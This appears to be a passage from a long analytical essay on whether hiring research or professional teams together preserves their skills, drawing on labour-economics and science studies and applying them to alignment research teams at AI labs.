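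*The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024), a later article for managers, describes employees who leave because they have lost their autonomy or do not fit the new culture. It names the departure of the founders and forced integration or relocation as important factors. One of its examples is Hybritech, a start-up that the drug company Eli Lilly had bought nearly four decades earlier. *Who leaves or stays after a start-up is acquired?* (Ballard, 2024) reports that most of Hybritech's senior managers left soon after the purchase because the two cultures clashed, and that Lilly's plans for diagnostics suffered. Many people who leave acquired start-ups start companies of their own, and some compete directly with the buyer.

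### Whether the receiving firm does better

A team's members can stay and perform as well as ever without making the firm more successful. Eckardt, Skaggs and Lepak (2018), in *An Examination of the Firm-Level Performance Impact of Cluster Hiring*, studied this in 112 American law firms. A cluster hire is a group of people a firm hires together, whether or not they come from the same place. Eckardt and colleagues distinguished comobility, how far the members had moved together from the same firm, from expertise overlap, how far they specialized in the same thing.

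Comobility lowered the receiving firm's performance. Expertise overlap raised it when the hires went into an area of law where the firm had little or no presence, and also when comobility was low. So a firm that wanted to start a patent practice seems to have done best by hiring several patent lawyers from different firms.

A firm that pays extra for a lift-out would hope for the opposite, and this result seems to conflict with evidence that analysts starting a new activity do better with old colleagues. But Groysberg and Lee measured the stars' performance, while Eckardt and colleagues measured the firm's. The theory behind the law firm study includes appropriation and integration as two reasons the results could differ. Appropriation means that employees capture the value they create. Five partners who can leave together can demand most of what they bring in, and people who moved jointly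 in Denmark did earn more than people who moved alone. Integration is harder when five people already have their own way of doing everything and can keep each other company.

Novelty may also matter, because five patent lawyers from five firms have seen five ways of running a patent practice and have to discuss which to use. This variety has drawbacks, since Phillips found that new law firms with founders from several source firms seemed more likely to fail. An established firm may handle this variety better because it already has rules for splitting profits and admitting partners, so the newcomers only have to agree on how to run the patent practice.

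The direction of causation is uncertain here as well. A firm whose own partners are leaving may hire a rival's group in a hurry and at a high price, then do badly because of problems that began before the group arrived. Firms can also hire too many people. *Enter the Rainmaker*, an article from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, reports on a study of 148 American law firms in which hiring partners from competitors improved a firm's performance only up to a point. If firms that hire big groups also tend to hire too many people, some of the harm that Eckardt and colleagues attribute to comobility could come from the number of hires.

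### Keeping the team together or mixing it in

A receiving firm can protect an incoming team's routines by leaving the team alone, or try to spread them by placing its members among other employees. The more it does of one, the less it can do of the other.

| Where the six work | Familiar pairs still working together | Projects with at least one newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| All on one project | 15 | 1 |
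| Three on each of two projects | 6 | 2 |
| Two on each of three projects | 3 | 3 |
| One on each of six projects | 0 | 6 |

Splitting the six-person team into two groups of three separates nine of its 15 pairs. How much that matters depends on the routine. In Kane's experiments, one member could carry a production routine to another group, so a firm that wants such a routine loses little by sending the newcomers to different projects. But people who learned to assemble radios together lost most of the benefit when experimenters reshuffled them. If a team's advantage similarly depends on its members having learned together, sending them to six different projects will give each project someone who knows only part of the routine.

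Keeping an incoming team separate does harm beyond preventing its routines from spreading. In *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Groysberg and his co-authors report that securities analysts performed better when they had more high-quality colleagues, including good salespeople and good strategists, who advise investors on their whole portfolios. Better colleagues also made analysts, especially the best ones, less likely to leave. A team that works apart from the rest of the firm gets little of this benefit, and nobody outside it is close enough to point out mistakes such as giving customers the wrong phone number. Its members also have less reason to see themselves as part of the larger firm, which would make their less obvious methods harder to pass on later.

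Mixing newcomers with existing staff can drive people away, if Kim is right about forced integration. It also requires people to have time for each other. The article on star hires warns managers not to assume that collaboration will happen on its own, because the best employees usually have full schedules. A newcomer placed on a busy project to spread her team's methods may spend her first year using the project's existing methods to meet its deadlines.

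A firm can ease the conflict by keeping the team whole until it is working well, and then moving people out one at a time. After each departure, the remaining members would need to go over again who knows what.

The receiving firm could also send incumbents to work in the team. In a team of six, this keeps all 15 pairs together, and each incumbent can learn one part of the routine from the people who perform the others. This is slow, because the team can probably take on only one or two learners at a time. It also requires the firm to release good people from their own work and the team to accept colleagues it did not choose.

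## What moves with scientists, inventors and their laboratories

Scientists often learn a technique by working beside people who have mastered it, just as a firm's existing employees can learn from a newly hired team by joining it. In *The TEA Set*, Harry Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, which they could hardly have learned in any other way. A Canadian defence laboratory announced this carbon dioxide laser in early 1970. It ran at atmospheric pressure, about twice the highest pressure anyone else had achieved. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from.

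This was a small project by the standards of physics. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for things any laser laboratory would have, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one that already had a working laser. They visited and telephoned, often more than once, or sent someone to work there for a longer period. Four of the 12 links Collins traced between laboratories involved one of these working stays.

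### What the laser papers left out

Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article proves you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some hosts answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, and visitors who didn't know what mattered couldn't ask about it. The hosts could have written the answers down, so this was secrecy rather than tacit knowledge.

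Other omissions were accidental. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a scientist who builds the laser from a circuit diagram. One part is a large, heavy capacitor, which he naturally puts on the bench. The wire from the capacitor to the top electrode is then too long, and its inductance, which slows sudden changes in current, stops the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram correctly shows which parts to connect, but not how far apart they should be.

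Scientists with a working laser could also be wrong about why it worked. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

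He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Similarly, if a firm hires the manager of a successful project to get its methods, but the manager has only read the reports, the firm may learn little more than it could by reading them itself.

Contacts mattered as well as skill. All but one of the 12 links grew out of some other relationship, such as a friendship or an earlier exchange of information. One began because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory. A scientist who changes employers can bring such contacts with her, although they may become more guarded if she joins a competitor. The British university laboratories seldom helped each other because they felt they were competing.

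Collins's evidence is a better argument for hiring one person than for hiring a team. Papers weren't enough, but one person who had built the laser, or had spent time with people who had, could apparently bring back the missing skill. Collins admits that the case suits his argument unusually well, because the laser was new and the work was experimental. He also doesn't claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although one American group started by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

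### When a co-inventor dies

*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) tested whether researchers also have team-specific capital by studying collaborations that ended because one of the inventors died. The study linked US patents to tax records for 1996 to 2012, identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and followed the people who had shared a patent with them.

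These survivors can't simply be compared with the average inventor. Someone with many co-inventors is more likely to lose one, and she is also likely to be more successful. Jaravel and colleagues therefore paired each inventor who died with a living one who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents. They assigned the living inventor an imaginary death in the same year as the real one, and used that person's co-inventors as the comparison group. This gave them 14,150 real survivors and 13,350 comparison inventors. The effect of a death is then:

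effect = (change in survivors' outcomes) − (change in comparison inventors' outcomes)

As an invented example, survivors' average earnings might rise from $170,000 to $178,000 over eight years, while the comparison group's rise from $170,000 to $185,000. The survivors earn more than before, but $7,000 a year less than they would have if their colleagues had lived.

The real loss after eight years was also about $7,000 a year, or 4% of earnings. Patents fell more, by 15%, when Jaravel and colleagues weighted them by how often later inventors cited them. They compare the earnings loss to about half the benefit of a year of schooling.

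The estimates come from a regression, which in simplified form is:

earnings = b₁ × (after a real death) + b₂ × (after a real or imaginary death) + individual, age and year effects + error

The two terms in brackets equal 1 in the years they describe and 0 otherwise. The study included only people who had shared a patent before the real or imaginary death, so they were probably doing unusually well around that time and might have done less well afterwards anyway. The coefficient b₂ captures any such decline, so b₁ measures the effect of losing a colleague. For total earnings, b₁ was −$3,873 a year, more than four times its standard error. This is smaller than the eight-year loss because the loss grew gradually and b₁ averages over all the years after a death.

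This design deals with selection much better than studies of voluntary moves can. Inventors in both groups had chosen their co-inventors, but the survivors didn't choose when the collaboration ended. A long illness could still bias the comparison if the survivor's work began to suffer before the death. But the two groups' earnings and patents didn't diverge until after the death, and the results held when the researchers left out anyone who had claimed tax deductions for high medical expenses.

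### What the survivors had lost

To test whether an inventor's death hurts surviving co-inventors by disrupting their firm, Jaravel and colleagues looked at inventors who had worked for the same employer as the deceased but had never shared a patent with him. In firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, these coworkers suffered no loss and even patented slightly more, perhaps because the death opened up promotions and resources. This suggests that when one researcher leaves, the damage to the source firm may be limited to the people who worked closely with him.

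The loss was about as large when one inventor had worked at a university and the other at a company. Knowledge of a shared employer can't explain the loss in those pairs, so the firm-specific part of the earlier sum (F) is an unlikely cause.

Part of the explanation is that the survivors had depended on a brilliant colleague who would have helped anyone. The loss was larger when the deceased had been a higher earner, and the researchers couldn't detect a loss when the deceased had earned clearly less than the survivor, though those estimates are imprecise. But survivors also lost a good deal when a colleague of similar standing died, which dependence on a star doesn't explain. The uneven losses suggest that if a lift-out separated a leader from her junior colleagues, they might suffer more than she would.

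The remaining evidence points to team-specific capital. Survivors lost more if they had worked closely with the deceased, and the loss of patents was much smaller when the researchers counted only patents made without the deceased. Jaravel and colleagues also tested whether a partnership's value comes from two inventors suiting each other from the start or from their learning to work together over several projects. The results favoured learning. If that is right, a firm can't quickly reproduce an experienced team by choosing equally talented people who seem likely to get on.

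However, a collaboration can continue after a change of employer, unlike after a death. Jaravel and colleagues took teams that applied for a patent in 2002 and examined the members' other patents from 1997 to 2007. About 30% of those patents included at least one other member of the team. Among the patents that belonged to a different owner, usually another employer, the figure was still 22%. An inventor who moves alone may therefore lose less from each partnership than one whose collaborator dies, although she may be leaving several partners at once. The deaths are strong evidence that team-specific capital exists in research, but they don't show whether a team that moves together keeps it.

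Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to fields after an eminent life scientist died. The scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published much more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. So a topic may do well after its leader dies, but with different people and ideas. A leader who only changes employers can keep defending her approach, so outsiders may be slower to replace it.

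### Who uses a new hire's ideas

A firm that hires an inventor may start using her earlier ideas because its other employees learn them, or because she keeps working on them herself. Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, separated these explanations by looking at who cited her old patents after she moved. Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations are a rough record of whose ideas they have used.

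In the 2010 working-paper version, Singh and Agrawal began with 3,976 patents, each by a single inventor who later changed firms. They matched each with a patent from the same year and technology class whose inventor had not moved. Then they compared how often the hiring firm cited the two patents before and after the move. Hiring firms had already been citing their future recruits more often than the matched inventors, so comparing only citations after the move would have overstated the effect of the hire.

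After the move, the hiring firm's use of the recruit's earlier ideas roughly tripled. The increase was 202% in the working paper and 219% in the published version, but from a very low base. The firm went from about 1.4 citations a year for every 100 of the recruit's earlier patents to about 4.

Almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own earlier work. About a third came from inventors at the firm who had not collaborated with her, and roughly a fifth from her new collaborators. Singh and Agrawal had expected her share to shrink as colleagues learned what she knew, but it remained high for years.

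The move has worked for the recruit, since she has carried on with her research. The firm is in a weaker position than the tripling suggests, because if she leaves, much of the extra work on those ideas will probably go with her, and she can use that when she negotiates her pay. The firm's gain will last beyond her departure only to the extent that other people can carry on the work without her.

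Singh and Agrawal can't fully rule out that firms hire people in fields those firms were about to enter anyway. The matched patents help, but a technology class is broad, and a firm may be interested in only part of it. Their sample also leaves out recruits who never patented again, some of whom may have become managers and spent their time teaching others. Leaving them out would make ideas seem to spread less than they do.

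For lift-outs, the most important limitation is that every patent in the sample had only one inventor. These are the ideas a person is most likely to be able to continue alone. If two people had developed an idea together and only one moved, the increase at the new firm might be smaller.

### Newcomers in university departments

Academic departments are useful for studying how newcomers affect their colleagues. Universities list their staff, so researchers can see every arrival and departure, including those of scientists who never patent anything. In *Learning by Hiring*, Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro (2016) followed 94 chemical engineering departments in the United States to study the research of the scientists already there, separately from the newcomers' own publications.

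Existing scientists benefited more from new arrivals if they had joined the department recently themselves. They also benefited more in departments where people often worked together and in those that covered a narrower range of subjects. Slavova and colleagues suggest that recent recruits have had less time to settle into the department's routines and are more willing to ask a newcomer for advice. In a specialized department, that advice is useful to more people.

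They offer two explanations for the benefit. Scientists may learn from the newcomer, or they may compare themselves with her and work harder. Both would raise output, but only learning would transfer any of the newcomer's methods. One way to tell them apart would be to check whether the existing scientists start using her techniques or just publish more of the same kind of work. A recent increase in funding could also explain why a department does well and hires at the same time, although it's less obvious why it would help recent recruits in particular.

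If a whole research group arrives and its members keep working mainly with each other, the existing scientists may gain less, as the basketball players did. Slavova and colleagues' results suggest that this risk is greatest in departments where scientists already seldom work together.

### Moving to join a co-author

Scientists can also build team-specific capital with people at other institutions before they move. Campbell, Di Lorenzo and Tartari (2021), in *Employer-Employee Matching and Complementary Assets*, used CVs and publication records to study life scientists at British universities. Scientists with more co-authors at other organizations were more likely to move to a co-author's organization. Those who did performed better after the move than those who moved to an organization where they had no co-author.

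Familiarity with the co-author explains only part of the improvement, because the scientists also did well on papers with colleagues they had not worked with before. Campbell and colleagues think earlier collaboration helps both sides judge whether a move will work out. A co-author knows how the scientist works and what the department is like. She may also be able to tell that someone is publishing little because his current laboratory doesn't suit him, which an ordinary hiring committee would find hard to see.

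The co-author can presumably also help in more practical ways, such as by introducing the newcomer to people and explaining how to get time on a shared instrument. The newcomer would then learn the new university's ways faster, so knowing the co-author would also help his work with other people. But scientists who have a co-author at an attractive university may also be better connected in general, and so would have found new collaborators wherever they went.

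These moves complicate the comparison between people who move alone and people who move with colleagues. A scientist who joins an old co-author appears in employment records as having moved alone, but he has a familiar colleague from his first day. Counting him among the solo movers makes solo moves look better than they would be for someone who knew nobody. An employer that hires people who have already worked with its staff might get some of the benefits of a lift-out without needing several people to resign together.

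### How much the new university matters

Scientists who move to a better university might do better work there, because it may have newer equipment, stronger students and more famous colleagues. In the preprint *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, Yan and Ni (2026) tested this with 11,535 US professors who changed universities between 2011 and 2020. They ranked universities by prestige, based on where professors moved from and to. About 35% of moves were to a higher tier, 20% to a lower one and the rest within the same tier.

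Professors often move when their careers are already going well, so comparing their output before and after a move would credit the new university with earlier progress. Yan and Ni fitted a straight line to each professor's output before the move and measured how far later output departed from it. On average, publication counts stayed within about 5% of the prediction in every year after the move. Even professors who moved to more prestigious universities showed no lasting gain. The citation impact of movers' papers was about 11% below the prediction after four years.

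Using a straight line to forecast a young professor's output is risky when that output has been rising quickly, because such growth usually slows whether or not the professor moves. Yan and Ni therefore also matched 6,837 movers with similar professors who had stayed, and again found almost no difference. Full professors may be an exception. They published 4 to 5% less after moving, but their citation impact was 25 to 35% higher five years later. This could mean they wrote fewer but better papers, though the result comes from one of several subgroups Yan and Ni examined.

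Professors therefore seem to maintain their performance after a move better than the star securities analysts did. In terms of the earlier sum, either professors have little firm-specific or team-specific capital, or they keep most of it when they move. The evidence from co-inventors' deaths suggests that researchers do have team-specific capital. Professors can keep some of it by continuing to write papers with their old colleagues from a distance. The share of their co-authors who were new rose by only about two percentage points after a move, which suggests that most professors didn't have to start again with new collaborators.

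Everyone in the sample worked at a research university, so even those who moved down the ranking probably still had a usable laboratory. Many probably also negotiated for equipment and space before accepting the job. The results therefore don't show that a scientist's surroundings hardly matter. They provide little evidence about what would happen to a scientist who moved somewhere without the instruments her work requires.

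The data also track only professors, so they don't show who else in a laboratory moved. A biologist who brings four of her researchers and a freezer full of samples counts the same as one who arrives alone and hires new staff, though the first move is close to a lift-out. If many professors bring their teams, they may keep up their output partly for that reason. A better test would compare professors who moved with their teams to those who moved alone, which would require records of junior researchers as well.

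### How research differs from professional services

Researchers publish much more of what they know than lawyers or accountants do. This should make it easier for an organization to continue its research after a team leaves, and for others to take up the work without hiring anyone. Publication also helps colleagues who no longer share an employer to keep working together. These effects reduce the advantage of moving as a team. But published work can still omit details as small as the length of a wire, and scientists who keep their methods secret for commercial or military reasons lose most of these benefits.

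Equipment also matters more in experimental research. A lawyer can advise a client from almost any desk, but a physicist may need an apparatus whose quirks she has spent years learning. One scientist told Collins that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. A team that leaves such a machine behind still knows how to get it working, but may have to build another before it can use that knowledge. The importance of equipment here is mostly a judgement based on how experiments work. Yan and Ni's study offers little evidence on it, because nearly all the professors they studied had somewhere suitable to go. Inexpensive equipment can also be hard to reproduce, and people who had the plans for a laser costing less than £2,000 still failed to make it work.

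Clients make studies of accountants and lawyers hard to interpret, but they are less of a problem in studies of scientists and inventors. A patent doesn't earn more citations because an old customer is loyal to its inventor, although scientists' friends and reputations can affect who cites them.

Research also takes longer to produce results. Securities analysts are ranked every year, and a heart surgeon usually learns within days or weeks whether a patient will survive. Inventors whose colleagues died fell behind gradually, and more slowly in technologies where inventions take longer to develop. A research group that moves in January may spend the rest of the year publishing work it did at its old laboratory, so it can look productive while it is still settling in. The old laboratory may also look healthy if the people who stayed are finishing projects that the leavers started. A fair comparison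 would count only projects that began after the move, which may mean waiting several years.

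## Which parts of an alignment agenda a moving team would carry

The studies of analysts, surgeons, lawyers and inventors did not include alignment researchers, so applying them to an alignment agenda requires some inference. For example, interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, publish a good deal, as professors do. But they also need a frontier model to study, and their findings won't change anything unless the people who train that model take notice of them.

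An agenda like this has six parts.

| Part of the agenda | Example | Who mainly holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | Can we tell from a model's calculations that it is flattering a user? | One person, or anyone who reads the papers |
| Published methods | A paper on how to find the relevant pattern | Anyone |
| Internal code and data | Software that records the calculations, and a year of recordings | The lab |
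| Practical judgement about experiments | A suspicion that a result is too good to be true | One person |
| Division of labour | Knowing who will check the result, and how | The team |
| Standing with those who allocate compute and train models | Getting the training staff to act on the result | The lab and, in part, the team's leader |

A research question usually fits into a sentence, so anyone can take it to a new lab. Deciding which question to work on next is harder, since a team may have twenty reasonable ones and time for three. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognizing dead ends as things people still do better than Claude, the company's AI model. A lab can acquire this judgment by hiring a team's leader if she makes these choices herself. But if six people make them together by arguing every week, the choices depend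 on a higher-order routine, and a lab that hires one of the six gets only that person's contribution to it.

Published methods are open to every lab, but papers can have gaps like those Collins found in the laser papers. A paper might omit a step such as discarding the first word of every text because the model handles it oddly. Someone who has used the method can explain this to new colleagues in a minute, so filling such gaps takes one informed person rather than a whole team.

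Internal code and data stay behind because the source lab owns them. The model stays too, and a team may have spent a year learning its quirks. But some of what a lab keeps to itself is secret rather than tacit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up might give others a roadmap. That worry makes sense only if a rival could use a written account without hiring the people behind it. One well-informed employee could therefore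 remember a lot of it, though she would probably have promised not to use it elsewhere.

A researcher can take her practical judgement about experiments to a new lab, just as a baker can take her feel for dough to a new bakery. Her judgement will be somewhat less reliable until she gets used to a different model. Only the division of labour requires several people to move, because it consists of what they expect from each other.

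A team's standing with managers is the hardest part to move. Interpretability researchers need the same computing power that labs use to train and run their models, so managers have to choose between competing requests. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Anthropic cautions that this is an imperfect measure of how much a lab cares about safety, since some safety research takes more time than compute. Still, a team that wants part of that small share needs somebody to argue for it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, but it exempts alignment work. Managers there decide which work counts as alignment, so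 their opinion of a team could also affect how soon it can use the newest model in its research.

### An imaginary team of six

Suppose a lab has an interpretability team of six. The outcomes in the three cases considered here are inferred from studies of other professions, not from data on teams like this one. Ruth leads the team and chooses its questions. Priya designs experiments, Tomas writes the software that records the model's calculations, and Mei runs the large computing jobs. Jonas checks whether exciting results have ordinary explanations. Olu, who used to train models, takes the team's findings to the people who still do.

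The team has found a pattern that appears when the model flatters a user. Jonas once showed that an earlier pattern of this kind only marked polite sentences, so Priya now includes polite criticism and rude compliments in every test without waiting for him to ask. Ruth doesn't take a result seriously until Jonas has no more objections, but nobody has written any of this down.

If all six move to the same lab, all 15 pairs of colleagues stay together. They can argue productively about experiments in their first week, but they have no software, they don't know the new model, and Olu doesn't know anyone who trains it. Their research should therefore recover sooner than their influence. The old lab still has their papers and code. Its staff may even keep running the test for flattery, but nobody there will know whether a strange result indicates a real problem.

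If only Ruth moves, the five who stay still have 10 familiar pairs, the software, the model and Olu's friends who work on training. But they have lost the person who decided what to work on, and each may wait for someone else to take over that job, much as the imaginary radio team kept expecting its third member to remember the order of the steps. Ruth has her questions, her reputation and perhaps a promise of compute. But she may find that she never knew how Jonas did his checks, only that bad results stopped reaching her. If she had done each job herself in earlier years, she would be more like a football coach who can teach every position. The agenda could well survive at both labs, in versions that gradually diverge.

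In the last case, six labs each hire one of them. No two of them still work together, and the old lab is as badly off as when they all left together. Priya might improve the tests at a lab that already does interpretability, while Mei might spend her time running large jobs for other teams. Jonas's new colleagues may just find him obstructive. Professors could keep writing papers together after such a split, but employees of rival labs can't easily discuss unpublished work. The full agenda might survive at one or two of the six labs, probably wherever Ruth or Priya goes. Yet some of the team's ideas would reach six labs, more than in either of the other cases. Someone who cares about AI safety across the whole industry might prefer this outcome, even though it breaks up the team.

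### How to tell whether an agenda has survived

An agenda survives if people continue to work on the same questions with recognizably the same methods. A team's name is poor evidence of this, because a lab can keep an interpretability team and give it different questions. There is better evidence at both the lab the team leaves and the lab it joins.

| What to look at | Source lab | Receiving lab |
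|---|---|---|
| New projects | Those who stayed start new work on the old questions | The newcomers start new work on the old questions |
| Methods | New papers use similar methods and demand similar evidence | The same |
| People | The lab hires replacements for this work | Existing employees learn the methods |
| Resources | The work keeps its compute | The lab continues to provide compute after its initial promises run out |
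| Effect on models | Training staff still act on the findings | Training staff begin to act on them |

The first two signs are enough to tell whether the agenda has survived. Hiring and compute help show whether it will last. The effect on models is a separate question, because a team can publish for years without changing how its employer trains them.

For example, suppose the training staff at Ruth's old lab automatically run her test for flattery before every release and retrain any model that fails. Her work would still affect models after all six people had left. But if nobody there is asking new questions, the lab has lost the agenda even though it still has the tool. At the new lab, the six researchers could continue the agenda without affecting any models, because nobody in training reads their reports.

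The effect on training is the hardest for an outsider to observe. In system cards, which describe a new model and how it was tested, labs may mention that they used an interpretability method. This doesn't show that the result changed anyone's decision. Stronger evidence would be a lab's account of a problem it found with the method and how it changed the next model as a result. Since labs leave out much of this to protect secrets, a lack of published examples is only weak evidence that a team has no influence.

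The receiving lab's earlier work also matters. Some firms were already citing inventors before hiring them, and a lab may likewise have been about to start interpretability work anyway. If so, the newcomers deserve less of the credit for it.

### Seven predictions

The studies of other professions suggest seven predictions. The confidence levels apply only to the direction of each prediction, because the size of an effect among accountants or surgeons is a poor guide to its size in an AI lab.

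1. After a move, a team whose members have worked together for years will start producing new research sooner than equally able people who have just met. People who learned to assemble radios together did better than reshuffled groups, familiar software teams made fewer errors, and inventors lost earnings and patents when a close co-inventor died. Confidence: fairly high.

2. A team that founds a lab will reproduce more of its old routines than a team that joins an established one. Law firms founded by former name partners resembled the firms they had left, but the difference between new and established firms in the Dutch accounting data could be due to chance. Confidence: moderate.

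3. Moving to a lab with a much weaker model or much less compute will cancel most of the benefit of moving together. Star analysts' rankings fell most when they joined smaller banks, and Arthur Kirsch's group failed even though he had brought 70 colleagues. Professors kept up their output after moving, but nearly all of them went to universities where they could do their work. Confidence: moderate.

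4. Other labs will take up published methods without hiring anyone from the team. Outsiders entered scientific fields in greater numbers after an eminent researcher died, though nobody in Collins's study managed to build the laser from written sources alone. Software is easier to copy than a laser. Anthropic reports that AI systems given a paper's code and data could reproduce about 20% of results on one benchmark in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Repeating a result is easier than making the method work on a different model, however. Confidence: high when the authors release their code, low when they don't.

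5. The source lab will keep a version of the agenda if the people who stay include somebody who understands each main part of it. The San Francisco 49ers could still run their offence after losing key employees, and departures did less harm to law firms whose work was concentrated in fewer services and places. A lab may also end an agenda because its managers have lost interest, which these studies don't cover. Confidence: moderate.

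6. The team will disperse within a few years. In Kim's data, 12% of regular hires left in their first year. If each of six people had a 12% chance of leaving every year, an average of about seven of their 15 pairs would remain after three years (15 × 0.88⁶). Researchers with many outside offers may leave faster. Confidence: high.

7. Some of the team's old habits will do harm at the new lab. Experienced recruits at an American insurer brought habits that hurt their performance, and pairs of card players kept using familiar moves after the rules had changed. Researchers who are used to repeating every experiment ten times may run out of compute at a lab that expects them to repeat it twice. Confidence: moderate that this happens, low that it matters much.

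These predictions can conflict. A team that founds a lab should keep more of its routines, but a new lab may have little compute, in which case the third prediction could outweigh the second. If a long-established team founds a well-funded lab and still takes as long to get its research running as a group of strangers would, that would be strong evidence against the case for lift-outs in alignment research.

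### Where the analogy is weak

An accounting firm mainly wants to do good work for its own clients, but alignment researchers also want to change what other people do, including people at rival labs. Wezel and colleagues treated copying by a rival as harmful to the source firm, and inferred from the firm's closure that copying had occurred. An alignment team, however, may be delighted if a rival adopts its method. A lab can also close an agenda while continuing to grow, so we can infer almost nothing about the agenda from the lab's survival.

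The studies of other professions rarely measure influence. The closest measure is probably the analysts' ranking, in which a star may have dropped partly because she left behind the salespeople who promoted her work. Olu does that job for the imaginary team, but bringing him to the new lab wouldn't help much at first, since the people he used to persuade are at the old one. Moving together may therefore help a team's influence less than its research.

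Methods in AI also go out of date faster than methods in accounting. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of 2024 and most of 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this rough estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other labs are included. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

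If models change this quickly, a team that needs nine months to restart may return with a method for a kind of model nobody trains any more. Restarting quickly then matters more, which favours moving together. But the operating routines the team has preserved may soon be useless, which favours hiring whoever is best at inventing new ones. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether alignment research is speeding up too. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measuring whether automation speeds up capabilities progress more than safety progress, because existing benchmarks may not show this.

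### Whether automation makes team routines matter less

None of the teams in the earlier studies could hand most of their work to a machine. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of Anthropic's research and development AI performs. In this index, Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of that work from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. For more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction.

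All of these figures are self-reported, and a company about to sell shares, as Anthropic was in 2026, may want to look efficient. Anthropic itself says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Staff estimates are no more reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes polls and interviews in which users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report, for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's own assessment gives some outside support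 to the claim that AI is speeding up the work, but readers can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed.

Even if the figures are somewhat too high, automation probably reduces the value of moving a team. Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) could do much of what Tomas and Mei do, so Ruth would need to hire fewer people. Working through agents also leaves a record. Anthropic built its index partly from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A lab with such records could have an agent search them to learn how a departed team ran its experiments. That would help the source lab keep the agenda and reduce what only the team can offer a rival.

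Agents may also do some alignment research without any human team. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

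The opposing case starts from that last point, because choosing problems and judging results is the work that team members are most likely to do by arguing with each other. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI's list of its publications, reports a similar result from November 2026, when none of six models tested on Epoch's own work tasks met its standard for an employee.

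Anthropic's data on Claude's research judgement are mixed. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion to be better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model in November 2025. But on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time, which suggests that the models are useful but can't yet replace a researcher with good judgement.

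Automating one part of the work can also make the other parts more important. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its employees now have far more ideas than they can pursue. A team whose members already know whose warnings to take seriously can work through that backlog of code and ideas faster than strangers can.

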